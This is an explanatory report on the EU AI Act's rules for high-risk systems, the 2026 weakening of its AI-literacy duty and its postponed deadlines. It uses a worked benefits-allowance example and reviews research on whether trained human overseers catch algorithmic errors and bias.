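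The Act treats a system as high-risk if its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and identifying people by their faces, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The list does not mention child-protection hotlines, so a tool like Allegheny County's might fall outside it. A copy of Arkansas's algorithm might not be covered by the Act at all, because the Act applies to systems that infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. Arkansas sorted people into groups in roughly that way.

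### One benefits application under four articles

Suppose a European city buys a model trained on past decisions about who qualifies for a home-care allowance. The model recommends approving or refusing each application, and a caseworker decides. This is a high-risk use under the Act, so four of its articles would govern it once the postponed duties apply.

Article 13 requires the vendor to supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances in which it could endanger people's rights and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. If the model does badly on illnesses that come and go, such as multiple sclerosis, the caseworker should be able to find this in the instructions. The vendor in the earlier housing example would have found it harder to leave out the warning about irregular wages under these requirements.

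Even accurate instructions can mislead her, however. Suppose the vendor truthfully reports that the model makes the right recommendation for 90 per cent of people who qualify and 80 per cent of those who do not. The city has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 qualify:

| | Model recommends approval | Model recommends refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 800 who qualify | 720 | 80 |
| 200 who do not | 40 | 160 |

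The model is right about 88 per cent of applicants, but 80 of its 240 recommended refusals, or one in three, are wrong. As with the council's rent model, the share of refusals that are wrong depends on the local population. In a city where only 600 of 1,000 applicants qualify, it would be about one in six. The city may not know its own share until someone checks a sample of cases by hand.

Article 14 requires vendors to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Vendors must also help her stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, though it does not mention the opposite error, automation distrust. For face identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, much as Detroit now requires a second examiner. EU or national law can exempt the police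 from this requirement as disproportionate.

Under Article 26, the city must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. The article does not require a minimum number of training hours or a test. It does not mention time for oversight either, though "support" could reasonably include it.

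The Act requires people to oversee the system, but it does not require a trained person to consider every application. The city could arguably name one well-trained manager to watch the overall figures and give the caseworkers who read the recommendations only the general training that Article 4 requires. The manager might notice that refusals had doubled in a month, but she would not know that a particular applicant's doctor had written a letter that was missing from the model's input.

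If the caseworker refuses the allowance, Article 86 lets the applicant ask the city for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The city might write that the software recommended refusal because the applicant reported needing help on only three days a week, and that the caseworker refused because the doctor's letter confirmed this. The right covers decisions that significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

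The right to an explanation under Article 86 is most useful where a person took part in the decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and EU court rulings on credit scores already entitle people to an explanation of automated decisions under data-protection law. But the city has to give the explanation, and a caseworker can't describe the system's role accurately if the vendor has not told her what it does.

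### How the training duty lost its target

Article 4 covers all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk. Since 2 February 2025 it has required vendors and employers to act on "AI literacy", which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. The 2024 text required them to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff and others who use AI on their behalf (quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy*, 2025).

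In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed replacing this duty on organisations with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Parliament rejected this in March 2026 and proposed a duty to "support" AI literacy, and the final text follows Parliament's wording almost exactly.

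The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the version of the AI literacy duty in force since 27 July 2026. Vendors and employers must take measures to help their staff develop AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". They still have to take account of what staff already know, where staff will use the system and whom it will affect. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, so making an effort remains compulsory.

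The old wording required only best efforts, so it did not guarantee a result either, but it specified what those efforts should achieve. A regulator could have asked whether a caseworker knew enough to do her job. The new wording makes it easier to ask whether her employer gave her any training. The one-hour online courses in face comparison that Towler's team tested did not improve anyone's accuracy, but a police force that bought one could probably show that it had taken a measure to support AI literacy.

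### What regulators accept, and what businesses objected to

The European Commission published its *AI literacy questions and answers* in 2025, while the stronger duty was in force. In it, the Commission says that asking staff to read a system's instructions may often be ineffective and insufficient, and that organisations with high-risk systems may need further measures so that employees know how to handle them. This is sensible, because instructions that satisfy Article 13 could run to dozens of pages, and the caseworker would still have to work out which parts matter for the application in front of her.

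The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises that, in practice, the new duty means documenting training and awareness programmes rather than certifying each person's competence. Attendance records are easy to keep and easy for a regulator to check, but they don't show how competent people are. The surveys of Allegheny County's screeners had the same weakness, because they recorded how well prepared people felt. National governments decide the penalties for breaking the Act, and these can include warnings as well as fines.

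National regulators may not treat AI literacy as a priority. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the July changes by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, covers the new dates and bans in detail but leaves out the rewritten Article 4 on AI literacy.

Businesses objected to the original duty partly because of its cost. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, those consulted had found that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the burden on smaller firms in particular. The preamble mentions data on this but gives no figures. The objection is reasonable for a five-person company that uses a chatbot to draft emails, but much less convincing for a small recruitment agency whose software ranks job applicants, because the agency's size does not reduce what a rejected applicant loses.

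The other objection was that nobody knew what would be enough to comply. Data Protection Report noted that the Act "gives little away" about what compliance would involve. An employer could have paid for a course that a regulator later judged insufficient. The amendment reduces that risk by lowering the standard, but its new wording, "support the development" of literacy, is no clearer than the old "a sufficient level" of it. The Commission now has to publish practical examples, and a board of national representatives has to recommend common objectives, though this help could also have accompanied the old duty.

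### What applies now and what has to wait

The amendment postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Standards are supposed to turn a broad requirement, such as effective human oversight, into something an engineer can build and test. Without them, a vendor might design an override screen and then have to rebuild it when the standards arrive. The Commission had wanted to link the start date to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates.

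| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Support for AI literacy (Article 4) | Now, in its weaker form |
| Explanation to the affected person (Article 86) | Since 2 August 2026, at least on paper |
| Instructions, design and trained oversight (Articles 13, 14 and 26) for listed uses, such as benefits, hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
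| High-risk systems for public authorities that are already in use by then | 2 August 2030 |
| Other high-risk systems already on the market by then | Only after a significant change in design |

The case for delay is stronger for vendors than for employers. A city can teach its caseworkers how often a recommended refusal is wrong without a technical standard, although proper instructions from the vendor would make this easier.

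The last two rows of the table could matter more than the headline dates. If the city starts using its model in November 2027, it has until August 2030 to comply, but a private employer may never have to. According to the preamble, once a vendor has lawfully sold one unit of a system, it can keep selling others of the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A recruiter could therefore buy a CV-ranking tool in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26 to train anyone to oversee it.

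Most software changes often, so many vendors will probably lose this exemption before long. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system loses it if someone substantially modifies the system after the start date. This gives a vendor a reason to put off major improvements, including ones that would make the system more accurate or its output easier to question. Much will depend on how large a change regulators consider significant.

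Someone who is refused a benefit today and asks for an explanation may have to persuade a court that the right to one already has practical effect. Article 86, which gives that right, has applied since August 2026, because the amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But it gives rights only against users of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the postponed ones. The city could also point out that the Act as a whole does not yet bind users of older high-risk systems.

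Until December 2027, EU law does not require the vendor of a benefits tool to give the city the instructions described in Article 13, or require the city to give a trained person authority over the tool. The caseworker should get some AI training. Data-protection law still covers fully automated decisions, but if she refused the application herself after reading a score, the applicant's right to reasons depends mainly on national law.

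### Whether a trained overseer protects people

The Act relies on a competent person with enough authority to catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green of the University of Michigan's Ford School challenges this reliance in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that, on the available evidence, people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm.

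In the city's case, the vendor could say that its model only makes recommendations, and the city could say that a trained caseworker reviews them all. If she misses most of the 80 wrong refusals, both can blame her, although neither has shown that anyone in her position could have done better. Green thinks the benefits of training are inconsistent, which fits the mixed results of the AI-literacy training trials. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) also quotes him as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

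Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

The Commission's research centre has since tested overseers in an experiment that supports part of his argument. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Unlike many earlier experiments on AI advice, this one used people who do similar work for a living.

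The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to play the applicants. To simulate work, each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to give back to the lender. The researchers trained two kinds of model on the results. The "generic" kind included gender and nationality among its inputs, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving both inputs out of the "fair" kind lowered measured accuracy for lending from about 92 to 85 per cent.

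The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. Those with AI saw how it had graded each characteristic, and those with the generic AI were told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the person they chose did well at the sums or repaid more of the loan.

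Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were no less likely to follow the generic system than the fair one, despite the warning.

The professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always accepting the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were averse to algorithms rather than prone to automation bias. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, by contrast, people followed moderately biased advice almost exactly.

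Caseworkers who reject nearly half of a system's recommendations are not necessarily thinking for themselves. The professionals in the experiment often disagreed with the system, but partly because they preferred applicants of a certain gender or nationality, and the system's bias still affected their choices. An employer therefore learns little from counting overrides unless someone also checks who benefited from them. Article 14's warning about automation bias would not have addressed this problem, and might have encouraged people to reject fair advice.

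The overseers' task may have been harder in the experiment than it would be at work. They could not phone an applicant or read a reference, so they had little information beyond what the system had. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they added value by judging an applicant's specific situation, which the experiment gave them almost no chance to do. The payments also rewarded them for picking whoever was likely to perform best, even if the prediction relied on gender. Real employers can create similar pressure. The interviewees said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

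In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's researchers said that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. They recommended giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and monitoring the results of decisions made with AI. They hoped the findings would inform the standards and guidelines for the AI Act.

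### The conditional defence of oversight

Defenders of oversight mostly accept that it often fails, but deny that it has to. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point to cases in which operators did catch a system's errors. Allegheny County's screeners are another example, since they partly made up for scores that a software fault had distorted. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risks if she meets four conditions:

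- She has the power to change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none, and neither does an office that ignores her objections.
- She knows enough about the system and the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
- She has control over her own actions, including the ability to keep paying attention. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles all day may be unable to stop her mind from wandering.
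- She wants to prevent the harm.

The Act's requirements for authority, competence and training cover the first two conditions fairly well. They do much less for the third, because a caseworker with 60 files to finish by Friday may not read them properly even if she has all the necessary training. The Commission's experiment calls the fourth into question. A caseworker who thinks that most applicants exaggerate their needs will use her authority to refuse people whom the model would have approved, even if she is taught more about the model.

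Sterz and colleagues add that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. By the same reasoning, a city cannot fairly blame a caseworker who lacked the power, information or time to prevent a mistake. If courts and regulators took this view, vendors and agencies could not pass responsibility to someone who was never able to exercise it, which would answer part of Green's second objection.

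Others value oversight for reasons beyond preventing mistakes. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) links it to human dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and says that people are more likely to trust a system if they know a person is involved. An applicant may well prefer to be heard by a person, even if the decision stays the same. But the trust argument also illustrates Green's concern. If a named overseer makes the public trust a system without improving its decisions, people will be less inclined to challenge wrong ones.

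A better division of work could make the overseer more effective. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system gives a set of possible answers that very likely includes the right one. If the set contains a single answer, the system decides alone, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this made the combined decisions more accurate.

In a simpler version, the city could automatically approve the 760 applications that the model recommended for approval and have a caseworker spend half an hour on each of the other 240. She would need 120 hours, instead of the 500 needed to review all 1,000. The city would grant 40 allowances to people who do not qualify, but a caseworker would read the file before anyone was refused, and she would have time to phone the applicant's doctor.

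Green and his critics could probably agree on testing such an arrangement before relying on it. The Act only partly requires this. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe how they will oversee it. This article has also been postponed until December 2027 for this kind of system. But even under Article 27, the city could describe a trained caseworker with full authority to override the model without ever measuring how many of the 80 wrong refusals she catches.
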